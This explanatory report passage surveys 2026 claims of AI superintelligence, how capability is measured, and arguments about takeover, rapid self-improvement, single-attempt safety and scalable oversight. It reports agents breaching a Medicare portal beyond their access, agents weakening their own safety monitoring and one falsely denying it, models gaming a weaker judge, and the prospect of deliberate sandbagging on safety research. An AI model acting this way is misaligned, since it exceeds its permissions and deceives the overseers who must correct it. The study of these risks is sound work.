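However, the winner of that comparison was a person working with an AI. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that they worked together for about six weeks. Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue, and Claude developed the arguments, eventually far surpassing Alpöge, who does not yet understand all of them. Choosing the right approach may have been the hardest part, or it may only have saved Claude a week of searching. Finding out would require repeating the project without Alpöge's guidance.

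Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and others are still checking it. If it is correct, a single human was able to prove the hypothesis, although proving it in six weeks would still be remarkably fast.

Human guidance matters less in the case of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the number of steps any method needs grows at least as fast as 2<sup>cn</sup>, for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted this in October with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic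 (2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

The new exponent grows more slowly than n. If it grew like the square root of n, a simpler rate than the real one, 10,000 variables would take about 2<sup>100</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>10,000</sup>. That is a large theoretical improvement, but 2<sup>100</sup> steps is still far too many to run in practice.

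The results of late 2026 extend into physics, where they are harder to judge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for quantum gravity among the AI-assisted results of ten days in November. A proof checker can confirm that such a theory is consistent with its assumptions, but only observations can show that it describes gravity. VentureBeat also notes that humans still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. They don't always have to be experts. A 16-year-old student solved conjectures that month with an AI pipeline on her laptop.

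### What a success rate adds to a single proof

A single proof doesn't show how often a system fails, or whether someone chose the problem because it suited the system.

OpenAI provided some of this information on 6 October, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

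If OpenAI had published only the best manuscript, readers could not have told whether the model succeeds at 9% of problems or at one in 4,000. Knowing the 9% rate, mathematicians can predict that the model would make progress on roughly 4 to 15 of another 100 problems of the same kind. The rate also shows that the model fails on more than nine in ten such problems, even though it can produce impressive results.

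Making progress on only 9% of these open problems does not make the model worse than mathematicians, who had solved none of them. But the comparison is unfair to mathematicians too, because open problems are by definition ones that nobody has solved. "Progress" also includes partial solutions as well as full ones, and the rate might be much higher with more than one attempt at each problem.

Comparing a system with the best existing results is somewhat fairer. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a test of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 math problems with a best known solution. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on 23 of these solutions, equalled 36 and fell short on 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who ran the test, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was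 that it obtained 23 of them across several areas of mathematics. These figures are from 2025, so current systems would probably do better.

Errors also become easier to assess when there are many results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, 0.4% of the total, the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs. The rest depend much more on human readers, who cannot have read several hundred papers in a day, so the error rate is at least 0.4%.

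### Forecasting and broad knowledge

Forecasting is a useful comparison because it involves incomplete information about the real world. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. The winner of a large contest usually needs some luck as well as skill, so this result doesn't show that the winning system is better than every human forecaster.

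Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

The bots' tie with ten professionals is impressive, but every definition of superintelligence that compares AI with teams requires the AI to win. Both teams may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict from public information, in which case even a superintelligence would have only a small lead. Nobody knows where that limit is, but the next few rounds should help show whether the teams are near it, because the bots would then be unable to pull far ahead.

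The evidence on broad knowledge also depends on whether a system is compared with individuals or groups. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. The paper that introduced the test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025), reported a best score of 8%. A specialist in one field would struggle with most questions from the others, so Fable very probably knows more of this material than any individual.

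Fable's score on the exam doesn't mean it knows more than experts do collectively. Experts wrote the questions and supplied the answers, so apart from mistakes in the answer key, they would together score 100%, and Fable could at most match them. The exam also consists of well-defined questions with known answers, so it can't show whether a system can decide which question is worth asking, learn a new job over several months or persuade a hostile committee.

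### The jagged profile

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

Their worked example uses AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the visual puzzles of the first ARC-AGI test.

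| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of 0. Gemini became less jagged between these versions because it improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

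For superintelligence, this method is better at finding weaknesses than at measuring strengths. On AIME, which has 15 questions, humans average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.5. Morris, Altman and colleagues also suggest capping z-scores at about 3, to stop extreme results from dominating the index. The index could therefore give the same mathematics score to a gifted teenager and to a system that had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

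A profile of the systems of late 2026 needs many more tasks, and good tests for some of them don't exist yet. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties and find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own thinking). They propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. This comparison could show that a system learns new skills worse than most people do, but it could not establish superintelligence, because even a large sample would probably omit the best person at each ability.

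When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, its clearest weakness was long-term learning, and they gave it 0% for storing new memories. That model is more than a year old, so its score is weak evidence about current systems. LeCun also focuses on learning when he points out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data and still don't have a car that can drive itself everywhere. Other users replied that the teenager had already spent 17 years learning about the world, and that self-driving cars safer than human drivers already carry paying passengers. The second reply is about how well the cars drive, while LeCun's complaint is mainly about how much experience they need to learn to drive and to extend that skill to new places.

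Reliability is another weakness, at least in tasks without an automatic check. Research that Anthropic began in summer 2025 found that as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer, models' errors become more incoherent, meaning they vary unpredictably instead of following a pattern. If a job takes 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only 37% of the time. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can reject a faulty step and let the system try again. Planning a company's merger has no comparable check, so the same error rate does much more damage.

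The available comparisons give roughly this picture:

| Task | Best current systems compared with people |
|---|---|
| Proving difficult theorems | Better than any individual at many problems, often with some human guidance |
| Answering academic exam questions | Probably broader than any individual, below the question writers as a group |
| Forecasting | About equal to a team of ten professionals |
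| Designing AI evaluations | Worse than METR's staff |
| Learning to drive anywhere | Much less efficient than a teenager |
| Social cognition, attention, metacognition | Unclear, because good tests are lacking |

Morris, Altman and colleagues describe a system's general level as a floor and its strongest abilities as spikes above it. Mathematics is now a very high spike, but nobody has measured the floor properly. They suggest that a system with high enough spikes could transform parts of society long before its floor reached AGI, so a low floor is no reason to dismiss such a system.

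### The case that superintelligence has arrived

The best starting point for this case is an argument by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, although he says only that superintelligence is arriving. In Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, Wang argues that proving the Riemann hypothesis was intellectually harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other academic field. He says AI has now done it, so a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from outperforming the best humans everywhere. In his view, the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

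According to Wang, OpenAI's o3 model began to excel at AIME in December 2024. The hardest AIME problems take more raw intellect than everyday programming or business tasks, but AI was still poor at much of that everyday work. Over the next two years, researchers closed many of the gaps by supplying knowledge and teaching models to act as agents. On this view, current systems are highly intelligent but still lack much of the practical knowledge and experience that jobs require.

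This case is much stronger than it would have been for Deep Blue, because language models like Claude can write software, answer questions about history and forecast elections as well as prove theorems. A general system that surpasses the world's best mathematicians arguably fits Bostrom's description of minds that greatly outperform humans "across many very general cognitive domains", if mathematics, computer science and programming count as "many".

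Wang's argument assumes that difficulty for humans predicts difficulty for machines. Chess gives reason to doubt this, since programs beat the world champion decades before they could reliably describe a photograph. Understanding AI suggests that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding, because that ability might not generalise far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. The forecasting results are some evidence against such a narrow limit, but forecasts, like work in those fields, can eventually be scored clearly.

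Setting aside know-how and experimentation as something other than intelligence is also a problem, because they are a large part of what doctors, engineers and managers do. An AI that can't run a clinical trial because it lacks the practical knowledge doesn't outperform people at running clinical trials, however easily it might learn.

### The case that it has not

Evidence from work that someone could do at a desk makes a stronger case for this side than LeCun's robots and cars, because most definitions of superintelligence leave out physical tasks. Models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Alpöge had to steer Claude towards a promising approach. Genewein and colleagues know this autumn's mathematical results and still describe current AI as not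 general enough to be an AGI.

These are failures at fairly ordinary professional work, which a superintelligence should do better than the professionals. They may also be the last few gaps to close. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that exceeds humans in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. If that 20% includes judgment about which problems matter, people may also have to direct the system's work in the other 80%.

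### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Musk and LeCun hardly disagree about the facts. Both accept that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Musk, who runs a car company, knows how well cars drive themselves. They disagree mainly about whether an extraordinary ability in one area is enough. The definitions introduced earlier give different answers for the same systems:

| Definition of superintelligence | Do current systems meet it? | Main reason |
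|---|---|---|
| Erler and Müller's domain-specific kind | Yes, as Deep Blue did in 1997 | One domain is enough |
| Bostrom's "many very general cognitive domains" | Arguably | It is unclear how many domains count as "many" |
| Level 5 of the 2023 Levels of AGI matrix | Nobody has shown it | Most tasks lack a comparison with the best humans |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Ten forecasters can still match the best bots |
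| Imas and colleagues | No | People are still better at some abilities |
| AI Futures | No | Agents still fail at much ordinary professional work |

Superintelligence has not yet arrived under any of the stricter definitions, which all require breadth, so the choice among them matters less for now than whether to require breadth at all.

Wang's disagreement with the sceptics is much more about evidence, because they differ on how quickly the remaining weaknesses will disappear. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told NDTV's summit in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, but acknowledged that models still struggle with tasks people find easy. Measuring a success rate like OpenAI's 9% on work that no program can check, and comparing it with the rate of human experts, would help to settle this. If AI soon beats experts at designing evaluations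 or choosing research directions, Wang is probably right that intelligence was not the obstacle. If it keeps solving famous conjectures while those abilities barely improve, its success in mathematics was a much narrower achievement than it looked.

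## Why are the risks of superintelligence thought to differ from those of human-level AI?

People who treat superintelligence as a separate danger usually give one or more of four reasons: it could become too powerful to stop, it could arrive too fast for anyone to react, its builders would get only one attempt at making it safe, and it would bring hazards that nobody has foreseen. AI can also do a lot of harm without outperforming anyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that systems far short of superintelligence had already made disinformation easier to produce.

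The risks of superintelligence might differ from those of human-level AI only in degree, in which case the same kinds of safeguards would work but need to be stronger, as a faster car needs better brakes. They would differ in kind if a safeguard that works on weaker systems, such as switching them off, stopped working altogether.

### Could a superintelligence take power?

The best-known argument comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, sets out most of its premises. In simplified form, the argument is:

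1. Someone may well build a superintelligence this century, partly because intelligent systems can help to build more intelligent ones.
2. An intelligent system can have almost any final goal, including one that people would find worthless (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any final goal (the instrumental convergence thesis).
4. A superintelligence would plan well enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that nobody could stop it from taking control of the world.
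5. Therefore, unless its builders gave it the right goals or found some other way to control it, it would probably take over Earth's resources and end human civilisation as we know it.

Only the fourth premise distinguishes superintelligence from human-level AI. A system as capable as an ordinary office worker might also resist being switched off, but people could usually switch it off anyway.

Bostrom supports this premise by comparing people with other animals. He said in a 2015 interview, recounted in a Notes from the Circus essay, that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do because intelligence makes humans more powerful. The essay objects that the comparison doesn't identify which of a machine's abilities would give it power over people who oppose it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes more specific routes, in which a system either destroys humanity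 quickly, for example by designing new technology, or gradually accumulates more money and influence than people have.

The third premise is also less secure than it looks, because it assumes that the system has some lasting goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, writes that power and resources "further most AI goals". *A critique of MIRI's The Problem* objects that MIRI says very little about what those goals would be. MIRI doesn't need to name them if the premise is true, because a system with the goal of calculating digits of pi and one with the goal of curing malaria could both use more computers. But a system that answers a question and then stops has little use for a power station, and Notes from the Circus points out that nobody can infer a stable goal in a particular model from the theory alone.

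The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the fourth premise. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. *AGI is not a milestone*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes capability, a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, its ability to change the environment. Power depends on what people connect the system to, so a program that could plan a perfect bank robbery couldn't carry it out without accounts, tools or accomplices.

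Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage by building advanced AI first. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to develop AI, so its secrets spread quickly, and they put Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind American ones in 2025. Whether such a lead is harmless depends on how much AI improves in six months, which is the subject of the argument from speed.

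A capable enough system could, however, obtain access that nobody meant to give it, since skill at hacking or persuasion is largely skill at gaining power. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human teams with simple tools are already close to the limit of what anyone could do.

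The forecasting half of the prediction has held up so far, but barely. By summer 2026 the best bots had caught up with a team of professionals, though not all the questions were about geopolitics. A clear win for the bots would count against the prediction. There is no comparable contest for persuasion. Even an AI that is no more persuasive than a good salesperson could talk to millions of people at once.

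Another reply is that companies will voluntarily hand power to AI if it is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and fires people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AI had good goals. He wants politics to prevent it. He and Kapoor acknowledge that their view is as much a recommendation as a forecast. They make a good case that people could keep powerful AI systems under close control, but this doesn't show that everyone will.

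### Does "intelligence" mean the same thing throughout?

*Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2022) argues that Bostrom's case for existential risk works only if "intelligence" changes meaning partway through. A machine that surpasses people in all areas and escapes their control would need general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to achieve them. The claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to an end. A chess engine, for example, is very good at finding ways to win at chess but does not consider whether to pursue a different goal.

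A superintelligence with general intelligence could reconsider a plan to turn the planet into paperclips. Müller and Cannon see much less reason to expect an AI with only instrumental intelligence to become superior to people at everything.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2021 that the original argument survives. One way to defend it is to use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. Notes from the Circus reports that Bostrom himself defines intelligence roughly as the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Engineering, military planning and persuasion all involve finding means to ends, so a system could be very good at them without caring about ethics. It might even understand ethics very well, to predict how people will vote, and still not act on it.

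A system that is able to question a goal may also still keep it. Many people have thought carefully about whether to eat meat and gone on eating it. A machine that reconsidered its goals would presumably judge the alternatives by values it already had, and those values might be no better than the goals.

The charge therefore shows how much evidence the argument needs, but doesn't refute it. Systems in 2026 have enormous instrumental skill in mathematics, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that they could outmanoeuvre a government, just as it would be to infer it from a win at chess.

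### Could improvement be too fast for people to react?

Good's idea that machines will design better machines leads to an argument about time:

1. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so a system that does it better than people can produce a better system.
2. The better system can repeat the process sooner.
3. People need months or years to notice a new danger, agree on a response and carry it out.
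4. Therefore, AI could go from about human level to far beyond it before people respond.

Good expected very little warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety plans, quotes his 1959 prediction of "only a very short transition period" before there were many very good machines. He predicted this because he thought no machine would be really useful until it was close to the critical size. That assumption turned out to be wrong, since people have used much weaker systems at work for years and have had time to study them.

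Genewein and colleagues give more durable reasons to expect speed. Besides being easy to copy, digital systems can read several books in seconds, hold far more in working memory than a person, and move to a better computer, perhaps even while running. All these advantages grow as computers improve, whereas a person using a better computer would not think any faster.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that research usually yields diminishing returns. Computer chips are his best example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but economists found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each generation of AI will be better at research but will also face harder problems.

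Shah and colleagues discuss an economic model that shows when one of these effects outweighs the other:

growth rate of A = θ × A<sup>−β</sup> × I<sup>λ</sup>

- A is the efficiency of AI software.
- I is the amount of research effort.
- β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.
- λ is how much extra effort speeds up research.
- θ is a constant.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so everything depends on the ratio r = λ ÷ β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

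| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 2.9 years | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. Thorstad's objection succeeds only if returns diminish fast enough to push r below 1.

Nobody has measured r for frontier AI research. Shah and colleagues report the closest estimates, by Erdil and colleagues, who studied other kinds of software. For computer chess, r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value of 1 is well within the uncertainty. In fields with poorer data, such as computer vision and linear programming, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model also overestimates the speed of progress by leaving out the experiments that researchers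 need to run, and underestimates it by holding hardware fixed.

AI researchers are divided too. In a survey that Shah and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines becoming able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Genewein and colleagues expect any acceleration to level off eventually, in an S-shaped curve, but they don't know at what level. That level matters for safety because an acceleration that levels off just below superintelligence would be much easier to survive than one that levels off far above it.

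Narayanan raises a different objection, which would apply even if r were high. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from a program that tunes its own settings to one that replaces all the world's AI researchers. Even the stronger kind wouldn't remove limits outside the laboratory, such as the 10 to 15 years of clinical trials that a new medical treatment often needs. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he adds that AI will often have to learn unusual cases by doing tasks in real organisations, which takes time. In the same debate, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether systems might instead learn skills in areas where data is easy to collect and then transfer them.

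These limits slow down some uses of AI much more than others. An AI system developing a cancer treatment has to wait for clinical trials, but one breaking into a power company's network does not. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories is therefore weak evidence that dangerous uses will also be slow. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related point that gradual early impacts do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Narayanan says that his framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, possibly from self-improvement, and he and Kapoor want early warning systems for such a discontinuity.

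### Would there be only one attempt?

Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this won't work for superintelligence:

1. While AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, people can survive their failures and correct them.
2. The first system that could overpower humanity will be in a situation that no earlier system was in.
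3. If safety methods fail in that situation, nobody will be able to correct them.
4. Therefore, the methods must work the first time, even though people could test them only on systems that could not win.

One of their comparisons is with space probes. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but once it is on its way to Mars they can't replace a faulty valve. MIRI (2026) concludes that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

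Shah and colleagues, by contrast, assume that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort, an assumption they call approximate continuity. If so, each system will be only a little more capable than the last, so developers can test their methods at every step and find mistakes before they become disastrous.

Past results mostly support this. One study that Shah and colleagues cite extrapolated average scores on broad benchmarks to models with ten times as much training compute and was off by at most 20 percentage points. Another predicted average error across 17 tasks to within 1 point. Scores on individual tasks jump more often, but they rarely go from chance to above 90% in one step. Shah and colleagues found only a few examples, including GPT-4's result on a test that its designers chose because it was hard for language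 models.

Some jumps also come from how testers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts only if every part is right. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time scores 11%. If it improves to 98%, its score rises to 82%. Someone who looked only at the final scores would see a sudden new ability, even though the model's accuracy on each part improved much more gradually.

Shah and colleagues accept some surprises in AI progress, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. For example, an AI that suddenly became brilliant at hacking would still need other abilities to carry out a complex plan. But they admit that if AI went in a single step from a chatbot to a system that could replace all human economic activity, they would very probably have missed some major problem.

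Continuous progress is a good answer to the fear that a superintelligence will appear overnight, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument still applies when capabilities rise smoothly. A 1% improvement could make a system able to win a conflict with humans for the first time, and its developers would never have seen how such a system behaves when it has a real opportunity. The good record of earlier systems would be misleading if they had behaved well only because they expected misbehaviour to fail.

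Developers could give a system what looks like a real opportunity and see whether it takes it. This helps only if the system doesn't realise it is being tested, and recent models increasingly seem to. However, a system would have to judge correctly when it could win. The first to try might well be wrong, particularly if its abilities were uneven, and a failed attempt would give people a very strong warning. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore most convincing if the first attempt succeeds, and less convincing if several incompetent attempts come first. Nobody knows which is more likely, and people might fail to act on the warning.

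It seems right that some failures would be impossible to correct, and this is a difference in kind. The separate claim that tests on weaker systems do little to help us predict when such a failure would happen is much less clear. Some space probes work the first time, usually because the ground tests were close to the conditions in space.

### Why Google DeepMind's plan stops short of superintelligence

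The argument from unforeseen hazards is that superintelligence would pose dangers that safeguards for human-level AI don't cover. New abilities have already brought new dangers. For example, a chatbot that only produces text can't copy itself to another computer, but an agent with network tools might. A superintelligence would presumably have abilities that no one has thought of yet, and developers can't design safeguards against dangers they can't describe.

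Shah and colleagues largely accept this reasoning, so they designed their plan for a system at Level 4 of the Levels of AGI matrix, one that performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work.

They explain this choice with what they call an evidence dilemma. For most risks, developers can release a technology gradually, watch what goes wrong and respond. This approach is unsuitable for harms that could seriously damage humanity. But safeguards designed very early rest on little evidence and may be useless or even counterproductive. Shah and colleagues therefore work now on risks from capabilities they can already foresee and postpone the rest until there is more evidence.

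Superintelligence would need capabilities that the 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues does not cover. One is learning so powerful that a system forms new concepts while it is working. This could change the system's goals after its developers had finished training and testing it, a risk known as goal drift. Shah and colleagues thought current methods were far from such learning, and in a July 2026 talk Narayanan still listed improving one's own concepts while solving a problem among the things AI can't do. The plan also postpones the case of a system that edits its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

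The 99th percentile is an illustration rather than a strict boundary. Their plan also covers concepts and abilities somewhat beyond those of unaided people, because they expect AI-assisted supervisors to be able to handle these. They don't expect such supervisors to be able to handle superintelligence.

They do have an outline for what should happen later, called bootstrapping. Human researchers make one AI system safe, that system helps to make the next one safe, and so on, until AI does the work better than people could. This requires each system to try its best. A system that developers have merely prevented from causing serious harm might deliberately do poor safety research, which people could find hard to notice. Monitoring and restricted access might therefore be enough to contain a human-level system, but not to get from there to a safe superintelligence.

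A sceptic could object that unknown dangers could be used to justify almost any precaution, because nobody can rule them out. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they could rule this out by calculation only because the fear was specific. Nobody can check the claim that a superintelligence may do something we haven't thought of, and stronger AI might also bring safeguards that nobody has thought of.

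The objection is fair if someone uses unknown dangers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It is weaker against the modest conclusion that a plan for one level of AI may not work at a much higher one. An engineer who certifies a bridge for cars can refuse to certify it for trains without knowing how it would fail under one.

Time is the more serious problem with postponing these risks. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities improve continuously relative to the resources developers put in, but they explicitly do not assume this over calendar time. In the fastest example above, the tenth doubling takes less than four months. At that pace, their plan works only if AI speeds up safety research about as much as it speeds up everything else. They expect this for the foreseeable future because safety and capabilities research involve similar tasks, but they find the longer term hard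 to predict.

### Would many human-level systems be dangerous enough?

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that human-level AI could be enough for a catastrophe:

1. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy.
2. Therefore, whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
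3. The copies could cooperate against people if they had similar goals that conflicted with human ones.
4. A group of that size, with ordinary human skills at hacking, business and engineering, could defeat humanity.

The second step is to calculate how many copies could run on the amount of computation used for training. If training takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and one copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> per second, the same amount of computation could run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is roughly one copy for each person in the United States. Shah and colleagues similarly note that automating current human abilities, then running them at much larger scales and speeds, could achieve things qualitatively beyond what people do.

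O'Reilly, a technology publisher, makes a less dramatic version of this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It says the essay only touches on "risks of scale", which arise because AI can do things faster and in greater volume than anyone could before. For example, one fraudster can write a few dozen convincing letters a day, while a million copies of an equally talented AI could write to everyone in a country in a morning.

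Karnofsky's third premise is the easiest to doubt. Large teams of current agents often work together badly, and copies that share a flaw could all make the same mistake. People would also have their own copies to help with defence, and at first they would control the data centres and power stations that all the copies depend on. But copies of the same model are much more likely to share goals than 300 million unrelated people, and the defenders' copies might share those goals too. The argument is stronger if one model does most of the world's work than if several companies build different systems that can check each other.

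AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause harm on a smaller scale. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so.

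A system doesn't have to be a superintelligence to get into places where it shouldn't be, since no system of 2026 is one under any of the stricter definitions. An opinion piece in ITWeb argues that such incidents should prompt investigation of excessive permissions, exposed credentials and inadequate supervision, and that talk of AI "going rogue" hides who gave the system its access. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power depends on the environment. But the agent got into Medicare's data even though nobody had meant to give it access, which counts against the idea that people simply decide how much power an AI has.

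The breach is weak evidence for a takeover. The Australian government and OpenAI both survived it, investigated it and could change their safeguards afterwards. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, it falls in the period when people can still learn from failures. The delay of about three months is more worrying, because a much faster system could do a great deal in that time.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

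In each of the four arguments, a problem gets gradually worse as AI improves, and in most of them a safeguard would also fail completely at some point.

| Argument | What gets gradually worse | What would be different in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Systems gain more access than people intended | People can no longer take the access back |
| Speed | People have less time to respond | Improvement outpaces any response, if r is high enough |
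| Single attempt | Failures become more costly | Nobody can correct a failure |
| Unforeseen hazards | New abilities bring new dangers | People can't understand a danger even after it appears |

None of these points has to coincide with AI outperforming humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies might become impossible to stop before any one of them was superhuman. A superintelligence on an isolated computer with a few careful users might remain easy to switch off for years. An AI that was superhuman only at hacking and biology might be more dangerous than one that was superhuman at everything else. The important threshold for the arguments from power and a single attempt is whether people can still stop the system and repair the damage. That depends on the system's abilities, the number of copies, its access and the strength of the defences.

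Speed is mostly a difference of degree. If governments could respond to a new danger in a week instead of a year, they might be able to manage an acceleration that would otherwise have been disastrous.

The argument from unforeseen hazards is most closely tied to superhuman ability itself. A million copies of a human-level AI can produce far more work than people have time to check, but an expert can still understand any one piece, so checking a random sample is useful. An expert might not be able to tell whether even one of a superintelligence's plans was safe.

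## How well can weaker supervisors oversee stronger systems?

If experts can't tell whether a superintelligence's plan is safe, they can't reliably train it to make safe plans. Developers turn a language model into an assistant largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training reinforces the answers that the reward model scores highly. This method works only if people can recognise good answers. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't judge on their own, sometimes with the help of weaker AI systems they trust.

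*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People who can't follow the code can still rate it, but their ratings will depend on things like whether it runs and how tidy it looks. Training on those ratings then reinforces code that runs and looks tidy, whether or not it is safe.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics and had a weaker model, Flash Lite, judge whether each solution was right. The judge approved more and more solutions, but the share of correct ones peaked and then fell, because the stronger model was learning to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge. The researchers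 could see the decline only because they had the correct answers. From the judge's approvals alone, they might have concluded that training was going well.

### When checking is easier than doing

Most proposals for scalable oversight rely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old, weak model, answered only 15.7% of a set of questions correctly. But when it criticised answers, a much stronger model agreed with its verdict 95.3% of the time.

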